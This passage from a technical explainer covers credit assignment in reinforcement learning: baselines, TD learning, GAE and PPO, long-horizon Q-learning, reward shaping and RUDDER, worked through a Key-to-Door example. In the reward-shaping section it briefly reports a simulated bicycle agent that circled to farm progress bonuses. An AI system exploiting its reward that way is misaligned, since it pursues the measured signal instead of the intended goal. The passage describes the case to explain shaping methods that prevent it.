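| Average | 55.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

These updates use a step size of 1. Every return is positive, so without a baseline every run reinforces whatever the agent did. The policy shifts toward taking the key only because the average push toward it, 28, is slightly larger than the average push away from it, 27.5. With the average return of 55.5 as the baseline, the algorithm reinforces a choice when the run went better than average and discourages it when the run went worse, but half the runs still push the policy in the wrong direction.

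The variance of the update is the average of its square minus the square of its average. It is about 1,276 without a baseline and 506 with one, which gives standard deviations of 35.7 and 22.5. Averaging over n runs divides the variance by n. The standard error falls to 0.25, the size of the signal, after about 20,400 runs without the baseline and 8,100 with it. Even then, the estimate would have the wrong sign about one time in six.

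The noise also limits the step size. With a step size of 1, following the true gradient would move θ from 0 to 0.25 and raise the probability of taking the key from 0.5 to 0.56. With the same step size, a single run with valuable apples and no baseline would move θ by about 50, which would make the agent practically certain to take the key or to leave it.

Leaving out earlier rewards makes no difference here because the apples come after the key. If the apples came first, the return from the key onwards would be 1 or 0, the variance would fall to 0.0625, and one run would be enough to meet the same standard.

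The best constant baseline for this task is 55.5, and the remaining variance of 506 comes entirely from the apples. A baseline that also reflected the apples' value, 10.5 in a poor run and 100.5 in a rich one, would give an update of 0.25 every time. Hindsight baselines are an attempt to learn a baseline like this.

### The baseline with the least variance

Williams wrote in 1992 that his analysis gave "no basis" for choosing among baselines, though in experiments an average of recent rewards often made learning much faster. The choice that minimizes variance is not hard to derive. For a single decision, write w for the squared length of ∇log π(a | s). The average update doesn't depend on b, so minimizing the variance means minimizing the average squared length of the update:

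E[(G − b)² w] = E[G² w] − 2b E[G w] + b² E[w]

This is a parabola in b. Setting its derivative to zero gives

b* = E[G w] / E[w]

The best baseline is therefore an average of the returns, each weighted by its squared gradient. Actions that would change the parameters more also affect the baseline more.

Dayan had already solved the case of two actions in 1990. As Weaver and Tao summarize the result, the formula becomes

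b* = π(a₁) E[r | a₂] + π(a₂) E[r | a₁]

The optimal baseline weights the reward for each action by the probability of the other action. When both actions have a probability of 0.5, as in the key example, this is the ordinary average. Keane and Gao (2022), in *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines*, prove more generally that, for updates based on a single decision, the value function is the optimal baseline if every action in a state has the same squared gradient. They expect this condition almost never to hold exactly.

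When the agent strongly favors one action, subtracting the average reward can do harm. Suppose an agent picks the better of two actions 90% of the time. The better action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0. With the same one-parameter policy, the gradient is +0.1 for the better action and −0.9 for the worse one.

| Baseline | Update after the better action | Update after the worse action | Average | Variance |
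|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.0009 |
| Average reward, 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.0576 |
| Optimal, 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

Using the average reward as the baseline makes the variance of the update 64 times as large as using no baseline, because the update is close to zero nine times out of ten and large the tenth time. With the optimal baseline, the update is the same whatever the agent does.

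This example is extreme because the reward depends only on the current action. Weaver and Tao studied tasks that go on indefinitely, where an action's return is a discounted sum of many rewards. They proved that as the discount factor approaches 1, the best constant baseline approaches the long-term average reward. Rewards far in the future hardly depend on the current action, so they are almost unrelated to the size of its gradient, and weighting by that size makes little difference. In a three-state system, they measured the error of 300 gradient estimates for each of a range of constant baselines. The best baseline was about 0.6 times the average reward with a discount factor of 0.4, and very close to the average with a discount factor of 0.99.

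A baseline that varies with the state can do better than any constant, and in principle the optimal one can be far better than the value function. Keane and Gao illustrate this with a gambler who flips the same coin twice and wins $1 for two tails, $2 for two heads and $4 for one of each. The gambler can choose the coin's bias, and the best coin lands heads 60% of the time. With the optimal state-dependent baseline, every pair of flips gives the exact gradient. With the value function as the baseline, some variance remains, and scaling up the prizes increases it without limit.

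On harder problems the advantage mostly disappeared. Keane and Gao added a learned optimal baseline to PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm, and ran it 50 times on each of two simulated control tasks, a two-legged walker and a lunar lander. The walker learned no faster, and the lander learned slightly more slowly. They also froze the policies and measured the variance directly. With plain REINFORCE, the learned optimal baseline left more variance than an ordinary learned value function, probably because it is harder to learn. It also takes more computation because it requires a separate gradient for every action in a batch. Bootstrapping, which replaces part of the observed return with a prediction, reduced the variance far more than either baseline, but it introduces bias.

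Most practical methods therefore use some version of the average return. *KL for a KL* (2026), which adds a baseline to a method for training one language model to imitate another, derives the optimal weighted baseline but uses the value function instead. According to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), a common choice for language models is the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) still uses the weighted baseline for long outputs from language models, weighting each response's reward by the squared gradient of the whole response.

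### Effects beyond variance

All of this assumes that a baseline matters only through variance, which seems natural because the baseline doesn't change the average update. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Beyond variance reduction* by comparing baselines that produce the same variance. The variance is a parabola in b with its minimum at b*, so b* + ½ and b* − ½ have equal variance. If only variance mattered, agents trained with these two baselines should learn equally well.

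Chung and colleagues tested an agent that chose among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. At first, the agent strongly favored the worst action and picked the best less than 1% of the time. They trained it with the natural policy gradient, a variant of REINFORCE that rescales each update according to how strongly the parameters affect the action probabilities. For the simple policy in this test, the method divides the update by the probability of the chosen action, so rare actions cause very large steps.

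Each baseline had 15 runs. With b* + ½, every run ended at the best action. With b* − ½, learning was faster, but some runs got stuck on the action with a reward of 0.7. Some runs with b* also got stuck there, even though b* has the lowest variance of any baseline. With the average reward as the baseline, all the runs moved toward the best action, though some were slow.

The sign of the update depends on whether the reward is above or below the baseline. If the baseline is low, almost every reward is above it, so the algorithm reinforces whatever the agent does. The agent then does it more often, and the algorithm reinforces it again. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. If the baseline is high, most rewards fall below it, so the algorithm discourages whatever the agent has just done and the other actions become more likely. This slows learning but makes the agent less likely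 to get stuck.

In a simpler test, two actions give rewards of 1 and 0, and the baseline is −1. Both rewards are above the baseline, so choosing either action makes it more likely to be chosen again. Out of 100 runs, between 5% and 22% settled on the action with reward 0, and larger step sizes made this more common. Chung and colleagues also proved that in some problems with three actions, the minimum-variance baseline has a positive probability of making the policy settle permanently on the wrong action. Any baseline between the best and second-best rewards avoids this, despite its higher variance, because every update then makes the best action more likely. Setting such a baseline requires knowing those two rewards, so the result is more useful as an explanation than as a method.

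The pattern also appeared in a maze of four rooms, with a reward of 1 in the farthest room and rewards of 0.3 and 0.6 in the rooms on the way. Low baselines made the policy predictable sooner and often led to a poor return. With the lowest baseline, the agent ended up reaching no goal. Higher baselines gave better returns, although the policies remained somewhat random and never became fully optimal.

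Williams had described a version of the problem in 1992. One simple two-action learner in the REINFORCE family always moves towards the better action on average, but it always has some chance of settling permanently on the worse one. He compared this to a random walk between two barriers, where a walker who tends to drift right can still get stuck at the left barrier.

Mei and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, explain why the average reward usually protects against this. They also study the natural policy gradient, with rewards between 0 and 1. Without a baseline, the method can settle on an inferior action and never recover. They prove that, with the true value function as the baseline, it reaches the best policy with probability 1. Lower variance can't explain the difference, because in both cases the variance of the updates grows without limit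 as the policy becomes more certain.

Their explanation is that the value baseline makes the updates less aggressive. By bad luck, an agent may pick the same inferior action many times in a row. Without a baseline, each pick adds a similar amount to that action's parameter, and the chance of trying anything else shrinks exponentially. With the value baseline, the update depends on r(a) − V. As the policy comes to pick action a almost every time, V approaches r(a), so the updates get smaller. The chance of trying something else then shrinks no faster than 1/t, where t is the number of picks.

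This difference in speed decides whether the agent can get stuck forever. Suppose the chance of trying something else is 1/2 at first and halves after every pick. The probability of never trying anything else is

(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8) … ≈ 0.29

Now suppose the chance goes 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The probability of still not having tried anything else after n picks is

(1/2)(2/3)(3/4) … = 1/(n + 1)

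which falls to zero as n grows. Sooner or later the agent will try a better action, and the baseline will then be too high for the inferior one, whose probability will start to fall.

An agent can take a very long time to find the best action. In one simulation, Mei and colleagues gave an agent 20 actions with noisy rewards. The best action's reward averaged about 0.97 and the next best's about 0.95, and the agent initially chose the second-best action 88% of the time. It took about eight million updates to find the best one.

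These results show that the variance explanation is incomplete, but variance still matters. The proofs by Mei and colleagues assume that the algorithm is given the true values, which in practice it has to estimate. They also concern the natural gradient, whose large steps make committal behaviour worse. Plain REINFORCE takes smaller steps as the policy becomes more deterministic, and Chung and colleagues prove that with two actions it eventually finds the better one. With a negative baseline, though, they found that it could stay near the worse one for a long time. In the key example, subtracting 55.5 reduces the noise enough to save more than 12,000 runs on a single gradient estimate. It also stops the algorithm from reinforcing every choice the agent makes.

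### Baselines that depend on the action

The proof that a baseline doesn't change the expected update fails if the baseline depends on the action, but there are two ways to repair it. The first applies when an action has several independent parts, such as the forces a robot hand sets separately on each of its joints. Wu and colleagues give each part i its own baseline, which can depend on the state and on all the other parts of the action, but not on part i. The log-probability gradient of part i still averages to zero when the other parts are held fixed, so the expected update doesn't change, and the baseline can remove noise that the other parts cause. The same approach works for a team of agents, where each agent's action is one part.

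Wu and colleagues tested this on an artificial task in which the agent has to match a hidden list of numbers in one step. Its reward is minus the sum of the squared errors. The baseline for each number can use the errors on all the others, which would otherwise add noise. With 12 numbers, the baseline made no difference. It reduced training iterations by 9.3% with 100 numbers, 11.8% with 400 and 11.3% with 2,000, averaged over five runs. They also reported faster learning on simulated walking tasks and in opening a door with a five-fingered hand.

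The other repair allows a baseline φ(s, a) that depends on the whole action, and then adds back what it took away on average:

∇J = E[(G − φ(s, a)) ∇log π(a | s) + ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) φ(s, a)]

The second term doesn't depend on the random return, and an algorithm can compute it exactly if there are only a few actions. The ideal choice for φ is Q(s, a), which removes all the noise caused by the random choice of action. Several papers in 2017 and 2018 used learned versions of this idea and reported large improvements.

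Tucker and colleagues checked whether those improvements came from lower variance. They split the variance of the gradient estimate into three parts, which come from sampling only some of the states, only one action in each state, and only one of the many ways events could unfold after that action. The baseline affects only the part due to the choice of action.

The key example has only one starting state, so the part of the variance due to states is zero. Without a baseline, the total variance is 1,276, of which 770 comes from the choice of action and 506 from luck with the apples. The ordinary baseline of 55.5 removes all of the 770. An action-dependent baseline, 56 with the key and 55 without it, removes the same 770, so it does not reduce the variance any further.

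Tucker and colleagues found something similar in standard simulated tasks, including a running robot and a humanoid. When they used plain returns, events after the action caused much more variance than the choice of action did once the ordinary baseline was subtracted. With generalized advantage estimation, which relies partly on predicted returns and reduces the variance from later events, a perfect action-dependent baseline would have helped. But the learned ones left about as much variance as learned baselines that used only the state, and both left much more than perfect ones would have.

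This left the earlier improvements unexplained, so Tucker and colleagues examined the published code for three of the methods. The code for Q-Prop rescaled the main term of the formula but not the correction term, which introduced bias. With both terms rescaled, Q-Prop did no better than TRPO, the standard algorithm it had outperformed. The Stein method's reported variance reductions of up to a million times came from a comparison that used a poorly trained value function, and adding an ordinary baseline gave about the same reduction. Its code also fitted the baseline to a batch of runs before using it on that same batch. A large enough network can memorize the returns in a batch, which leaves little to learn from. The third method, LAX, lost its advantage over an ordinary baseline once Tucker and colleagues corrected errors in its code for the control tasks.

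The biased version of Q-Prop learned faster on two of the three tasks. This was evidence for accepting some bias to reduce variance, not for the unbiased method in the paper.

Tucker and colleagues couldn't check Wu and colleagues' results because the code wasn't available at the time. The number-matching task is close to a best case for an action-dependent baseline. It has one state, one step and no randomness after the action, so all of the variance comes from the choice of action. The saving was still only about 12%. Tucker and colleagues suggest that these baselines could help more when a single action can decide the outcome, such as a step that sends the agent off a cliff.

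Tucker and colleagues got a more reliable improvement from a simple change to the value function. The simulated tasks end after a fixed number of steps, but the usual value network doesn't account for the remaining time, so it predicts too much reward near the end. They had the network predict an average reward per step, multiplied that by the discounted time left, and added a correction for the state. In their tests, this did better than adding either kind of extra baseline to TRPO, and it introduced no new bias.

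## Learning from late rewards by predicting them

REINFORCE can't compute a return until a run is over, and the return then includes the luck of every later step. Temporal-difference (TD) learning replaces the part of the return that hasn't arrived yet with a prediction. After each step, the algorithm compares its prediction for the new state with its prediction for the previous state, and learns from the difference.

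Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, explains temporal-difference (TD) learning with a weather forecast. On Monday, a forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday the forecast rises to 75%. A conventional learner would wait until Saturday to correct all the week's forecasts. A TD learner can raise its forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is in.

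For an agent with rewards, the change in prediction is the TD error:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The first two terms are the reward the agent just got and the discounted prediction for the state it has reached. The last term is the earlier prediction. The update moves the earlier prediction part of the way towards the newer one:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + αδₜ

where α is the learning rate. If the run ends at this step, the value of the next state is zero. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 learned in a similar way, and Sutton had used the method in 1984 in a system called the Adaptive Heuristic Critic. The 1988 paper was the first to prove that a TD method converges to the right predictions, for a simple class of problems.

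Learning from a guess can give more accurate estimates than waiting for the true outcome. Sutton gives the example of a board game in which a certain position is known from long experience to lose 90% of the time. A player reaches a new position, moves from there into the bad one, and wins anyway. A learner that uses only the outcome would rate the new position as winning. A TD learner would rate it as bad, which is more accurate, because the luck that won the game came after the bad position and had nothing to do with how the player got there.

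### A chain of ten steps

One-step updates can be slow. For example, an agent might always pass through a chain of ten states in order, receiving a reward of 1 on leaving the tenth and no other rewards. Without discounting, the true value of every state is 1. All predictions start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5.

In the first episode, every prediction starts at 0, so nothing changes until the last step, where the reward raises the prediction for state 10 to 0.5. In the second episode, the prediction for state 9 rises to 0.25 because state 10 now has a prediction of 0.5. Information about the reward moves back one state per episode and reaches state 1 in the tenth.

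| Episodes | State 10, one-step | State 9, one-step | State 1, one-step | Every state, full return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.989 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 19 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.5 | 1.000 |

In the last column, the algorithm waits for the full return and moves every prediction towards it. The reward changes the predictions for all ten states in the first episode. With one-step updates, the prediction for state 1 takes 19 episodes to reach the value that it reaches here in one.

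The full return works much better here because the chain has no randomness. If each step also gave a reward of +1 or −1 on the toss of a coin, the average return from state 1 would still be 1, but its standard deviation would be about 3.2, and a single run could return anything from −9 to 11. The one-step target for state 1 would include only one coin toss, plus the prediction for state 2. With a small learning rate, that prediction averages over many earlier runs, so most of the noise from the later tosses would cancel out.

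The order of the updates also contributes to this slow movement. Sutton points out that an algorithm could work backwards through a finished episode, updating state 10 first, then state 9, and so on, which would carry the reward to the start in one pass. But it would have to store the episode and wait for it to end, losing the advantage of learning at every step.

### Between one step and the whole run

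An n-step return uses n real rewards before it switches to a prediction:

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ)

This is the one-step target when n = 1 and the full return when n is at least the number of steps left in the run. In the ten-step chain, three-step returns move the reward back three states per episode, so it reaches state 1 in the fourth episode. Each target also contains the noise from three steps.

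TD(λ), the method in Sutton's paper, avoids the choice of a single n. It can be read as a weighted average of all the n-step returns:

(1 − λ)(Gₜ⁽¹⁾ + λGₜ⁽²⁾ + λ²Gₜ⁽³⁾ + …), with λ between 0 and 1

In a run that ends, the full return gets all the remaining weight. Setting λ to 0 gives one-step learning, and setting it to 1 gives learning from the full return.

Computed this way, the average would have to wait for the end of the run. An eligibility trace gives the same result without waiting, provided that the updates take effect at the end of the episode. Each state has a trace, which goes up by 1 when the agent visits the state and shrinks by a factor of γλ at every step after that. Whenever a TD error occurs, the algorithm changes every state's prediction in proportion to its trace:

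V(s) ← V(s) + αδₜeₜ(s), for every state s

In the ten-step chain with λ = 0.9, the trace is 1 for state 10 when the reward arrives, 0.9 for state 9 and 0.39 for state 1. After one episode, their predictions are 0.5, 0.45 and 0.19. With a neural network, there are too many possible states to keep a trace for each, so the algorithm keeps one per parameter. Pignatelli and colleagues describe several variants, including replacing traces, which cap the trace so that repeated visits to the same state can't make it too large.

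Sutton compared values of λ on a random walk. The walk starts in the middle of a row of five states and moves left or right with equal probability until it falls off one end. The task is to predict the chance of leaving on the right, which is 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6 for the five states from left to right. He used 100 training sets of ten walks each. When the learner went through each set repeatedly until its predictions settled, λ = 0 gave the smallest error and λ = 1 the largest. When it saw each walk only once, the best value was about 0.3, because one-step learning (λ = 0) didn't have time to carry the outcomes back to earlier states. Learning from full returns (λ = 1) was again the worst.

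The first result is surprising because learning from full returns best fits the outcomes in the training set. But with ten walks, those outcomes are partly luck. One-step learning settles on the values that would be correct if the observed frequency of each move were its true probability. These values combine evidence from different walks that passed through the same state, and they predict new walks better.

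### Actors and critics

An actor-critic method trains a policy, the actor, alongside a critic that estimates V(s). The critic can help the policy gradient in two ways. Subtracting V(sₜ) from the return makes it a baseline, which cannot bias the gradient, however wrong the critic is. Using V(sₜ₊₁) in place of the later rewards is riskier. If the critic is exactly right, the TD error for an action averages out to its advantage:

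E[δₜ | sₜ, aₜ] = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ) = A(sₜ, aₜ)

If the critic is wrong, the average can be wrong too.

In the simplified Key-to-Door task, a correct critic would remove all the noise from the apples. Its prediction rises from 55.5 to 56 if the agent takes the key and falls to 55 if it doesn't. The TD error is therefore +0.5 or −0.5, and every update equals the exact gradient of 0.25.

But the critic has to learn those values of 56 and 55 from the same noisy runs. The returns after either choice have a standard deviation of 45, so it takes about 8,100 runs for the standard error of the difference between the two estimates to fall to 1, the size of the difference. REINFORCE with a constant baseline needed the same number. The critic saves runs later in training, because the values of having and not having the key don't change as the policy changes. It can keep averaging over all the runs so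 far, while REINFORCE has to average out the apples again for each new gradient estimate.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, apply the idea of TD(λ) to advantages. Their estimator, known as GAE, is a sum of TD errors in which later errors count for less:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0, only the first TD error remains. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the sum becomes the discounted return minus V(sₜ), as in REINFORCE with a value baseline.

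The two parameters appear as a product, but they bias the gradient in different ways. Schulman and colleagues assume that the real goal is the undiscounted sum of rewards and use γ only to reduce noise. A γ below 1 biases the gradient even if the critic is perfect, because it changes what the critic is trained to predict, whereas a λ below 1 adds bias only to the extent that the critic is wrong. Accordingly, the best λ in their experiments was lower than the best γ. For a simulated two-legged robot learning to walk, γ worked best between 0.99 and 0.995 and λ between 0.96 and 0.99. The robot developed a fast, stable gait after the equivalent of 5.8 days of walking. Relying on one-step estimates alone caused what the researchers call a "prohibitively large" bias.

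The order of the updates matters here as well, so the algorithm updates the policy before the critic. If it updated the critic first, the critic could fit the latest batch so closely that all the TD errors would be zero, and the policy would have nothing to learn from.

PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is an actor-critic method that puts these parts together. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, describe a loop in which several copies of the agent act for a fixed number of steps, the algorithm estimates an advantage for every action with GAE, and both networks then train on that batch several times over. Training repeatedly on the same data can push a policy too far, so PPO limits the reward for moving away from the policy that collected it. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by its old one. For each action, PPO maximizes

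min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â)

where clip keeps ρ within the given range and ε is usually 0.2. If a good action had a probability of 0.10, the policy gains nothing more by raising it above 0.12. If the action was bad, there is nothing to gain by going below 0.08. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, this version averaged 0.82. Without the clipping, the average was −0.39, worse than acting at random. Clipping only limits the size of the change, though, and the advantages still determine which actions get the credit.

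### How far back credit reaches

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away keeps 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, of its value. If the key and the door were 500 steps apart, the door's reward of 1 would be worth less to the agent at the key than an immediate apple worth 0.01. A better critic wouldn't help, because the critic learns to predict the discounted value. Raising γ to 0.999 preserves 61% of the reward's value, but the return then includes noise from about ten times as many steps.

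The λ in GAE causes a different kind of decay. Suppose γ is 1 and the critic is untrained and predicts 0 everywhere. The only nonzero TD error comes at the end, when the reward arrives. With λ = 0.95, an action 100 steps earlier gets 0.95¹⁰⁰ of that error, or about 0.6%. If γ is 0.99 instead of 1, the action gets about 0.2%.

This second decay disappears as the critic improves. Once the critic's prediction rises when the agent picks up the key, the TD error for that action is immediately positive, and λ no longer matters much. Nearly all the credit for early actions in a long run therefore depends on whether the critic's predictions reflect what those actions achieved. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that PPO failed on long mathematical reasoning partly for this reason. They raised a language model's accuracy on AIME problems from 5.6%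 to 41.9% by training the critic in advance and setting its λ to 1.

Until the critic is good enough, these methods give the most credit to whatever happened shortly before the reward. Pignatelli and colleagues describe this as using closeness in time as a substitute for cause. An untrained agent may pick up the key, wander at random for hundreds of steps and then stumble through the door, in which case the last few random steps get more credit than picking up the key. Return decomposition is meant to avoid this by moving the final reward directly to the steps that earned it.

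### When the critic is wrong

Suppose an action is slightly worse than average, with an advantage of −1, but the critic overestimates the value of the state it leads to by 2. The one-step estimate of the action's advantage is then +1 on average, so training makes the policy take the action more often, and collecting more data doesn't fix this.

A higher λ helps if the critic's error is confined to one state. With γ = 1, the estimate adds the prediction for the next state in the first TD error and subtracts λ times that prediction in the second. This leaves a fraction 1 − λ of the error, so with λ = 0.95, an overestimate of 2 causes a bias of 0.1, and the estimate is −0.9, which has the right sign. But if the critic also overestimates the next 99 states by 2, the remaining errors add up to a bias of almost 2 again. Such errors are plausible because a neural network tends to give similar states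 similar values.

Bias can also come from what the critic can't observe. Sutton changes the board game so that a player in the bad position usually loses, but always wins after arriving there from the new position. The bad position looks the same in both cases, so a TD learner gives the new position the bad one's low value. A learner that uses outcomes does better.

The same thing happens in Key-to-Door if the agent's observations don't show whether it is carrying the key. The critic must then give the start of the apple room the same value with or without the key. If the agent takes the key half the time, that value is 55.5, the same as the value of the starting state, so the TD error is zero whether the agent takes the key or leaves it. The error from having or lacking the key appears at the door, where the critic predicts 0.5 and the reward is 1 or 0, and one-step learning credits it to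 the last step before the door. A full return would still favour taking the key on average, but it would include all the noise from the apples. The other remedy is to give the critic a memory, so its prediction can depend on what the agent did earlier.

### Predictions over thousands of steps

These problems get worse when the data come from a different policy, such as an older version of the agent or a robot exploring at random. Learning from such data is called off-policy learning, and it is attractive where new experience is expensive. The standard method, Q-learning, estimates the value of acting as well as possible after the current action:

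Q(s, a) ← r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over the next actions a′

The arrow means that training moves the estimate towards the right-hand side. The maximum tends to select actions whose values are overestimated, and updates then carry the error from each state to the one before it.

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) measured how these errors build up in a simulated combination lock. Each state has one correct action, which moves the agent forward, and one wrong action, which sends it back to the start. The paper compared one-step with 64-step Q-learning on locks of 256 to 4,096 states, with training data that covered the whole lock. The one-step version's performance fell faster as the locks got longer. Its TD errors were about as small as those of the 64-step version, meaning each prediction roughly agreed with the next, but its values were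 much further from the truth, especially in states far from the end. A larger network or a lower learning rate made little difference.

*Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) shows that the accumulated error scales with 1/(1 − γ) for one-step updates and with 1/(1 − γʰ) for updates that span h steps. At γ = 0.99, moving from one-step to five-step updates reduces this factor from 100 to about 20.

Longer n-step returns have their own drawback when the data come from another policy, because they include the results of whatever the recorded agent did next. If a robot made a good first move and then wandered around for 63 steps, the 64-step return makes the first move look bad.

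Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026), in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, use long recorded runs as limits on the predictions instead of as targets. The best possible policy must do at least as well as following the recorded actions for a while and then acting optimally. For a run from step i to step j, this means

Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) ≥ E[rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + … + γʲ⁻ⁱ⁻¹rⱼ₋₁ + γʲ⁻ⁱ max Q(sⱼ, a)]

Training adds a penalty only when the estimate on the left is too low, so poor later actions in a run can't lower the estimated value of a good first move. A second penalty lowers a later estimate if that estimate would imply that the recorded actions did better than acting optimally from the start.

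In the hardest test, a simulated humanoid robot needed thousands of steps to reach the goal in a maze and got no reward for partial progress. The success rates are averages over five tasks.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One-step updates | 0% |
| 4-step returns | 38.4% |
| 64-step returns | 6.1% |
| Long-horizon Q-learning, runs of 64 steps | 75.7% |

The rewards in this maze are never positive, so no correct value can be above zero. But in 14 of 15 training runs with one-step updates, the average prediction rose above zero and eventually passed 900. With the new penalties, the predictions stayed in the possible range. Across the wider set of experiments, the extra calculations slowed each update by about 5%.

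The inequality holds for averages, but the algorithm checks it against single runs, so a lucky run in a random environment can push an estimate too high. Abraham and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the robots' actions, and their method did at least as well as one-step learning at every noise level they tried.

Another approach is to shorten the chain of predictions that depend on one another. *Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) does this for tasks where the agent has to reach a given state as quickly as possible. The distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C, so an algorithm can estimate the length of a long route by joining two shorter ones. In the best case, a route of 1,024 steps takes ten rounds of joining, compared with about a thousand one-step updates in a row. This method depends on the structure of goal-reaching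 tasks and doesn't carry over directly to rewards in general.

Even accurate value estimates may not be enough to learn a good policy. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) identifies a separate bottleneck in the actor, whose choice of action depends less on the goal as the horizon gets longer.

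## Moving a final reward to the steps that earned it

Prediction methods like TD learning leave the reward unchanged. A designer can also change the reward, so that the agent is rewarded for picking up the key as well as for opening the door. This is risky, because training pushes the agent towards whatever earns reward, including behaviour nobody wanted.

### When an added reward is safe

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. To speed up learning, they gave it a bonus whenever it moved closer. They didn't penalize it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles near the start and collect the bonus on part of every lap. If each metre of progress earns 1, a lap that goes 5 metres towards the goal and 5 metres back earns 5, and the agent can repeat it forever. Subtracting 1 for each metre back would reduce the lap's total to zero.

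Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell turned this into a general rule in 1999. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding F to the ordinary reward is called potential-based shaping. In the discounted sum of these extra rewards, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the first and the last:

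(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The starting state determines this term before the agent acts, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the best policy doesn't change.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent going round in a loop can still collect positive shaping rewards. If the bicycle is 100 metres from the goal and γ is 0.99, standing still earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 100 if it stands still forever. Riding to the goal earns the same discounted total in shaping rewards, plus the real reward.

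For runs of finite length, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) requires only that the potential be zero at the end. Without this requirement, if holding the key had a potential of 5 and a run ended with the agent still holding it, the agent would keep a bonus of 5 for a key it never used.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021) restates. For any bonus that doesn't have this form, there is some environment and some reward for which no policy that is best with the bonus is also best without it. Later researchers found that the potential can change during training without breaking the guarantee, but other extensions of the rule were less safe. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), one group published a way to convert any bonus into a potential that depends on actions, and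 another group later showed that the conversion can change the best policy. The second group proposed shrinking the bonus to zero by the end of training instead.

For REINFORCE without discounting, shaping is equivalent to subtracting a baseline. The shaped rewards from step t onwards add up to Gₜ − Φ(sₜ), the return minus a number that depends only on the state. The ideal potential is the value function, which turns the reward for each step into the TD error, an estimate of the action's advantage. Someone has to find a good potential, because a poor one leaves the optimal policy unchanged but can slow learning (*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

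### Paying for changes in the prediction

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) uses finished runs to learn how much reward each step should get. It trains an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence and carries a memory from step to step, to predict the run's total return at every step. The change in the prediction at each step then replaces that step's original reward. If the last prediction differs from the true return, a correction at the end makes up the difference, so the total for the run doesn't change.

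In the simplified Key-to-Door task, half the runs end with the door's reward of 1. Leaving out the apples, a well-trained network produces these payments:

| Moment | Prediction, key taken | Payment | Prediction, key left | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Choice about the key | 1 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Apples | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Door | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1 | | 0 |

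Opening the door earns nothing more, because by then the network already expects it.

With the apples included, the prediction goes from 55.5 to 56 when the agent takes the key, then jumps to 101 or drops to 11 at the first apple. The redistributed reward for taking the key is therefore 0.5 every time, and the luck appears as a reward of +45 or −45 at the apple. An algorithm that updates the choice about the key using only the key's reward gets the exact gradient of 0.25 from every run. Adding the later rewards would bring back the noise from the apples. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore call a redistribution optimal when the expected future rewards are zero at every step. They prove that the average immediate reward for an action then differs from its Q-value by an amount that depends only on the state, so it ranks the actions in each state correctly.

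A critic needed about 8,100 runs to learn that the key was worth anything. This network could learn it sooner because it can learn from its last prediction. By the end of a run it has received information about both the key and the apples, which together determine the return exactly. In principle, one run for each of the four possible returns is enough to show that the key adds 1. To use the key in its last prediction, the network has to store the fact that the agent took it. Once it does, its earlier predictions also start to change at the moment the agent takes the key. Arjona-Medina and colleagues report that RUDDER had already solved one task while the network's early predictions were still too inaccurate to serve as a critic.

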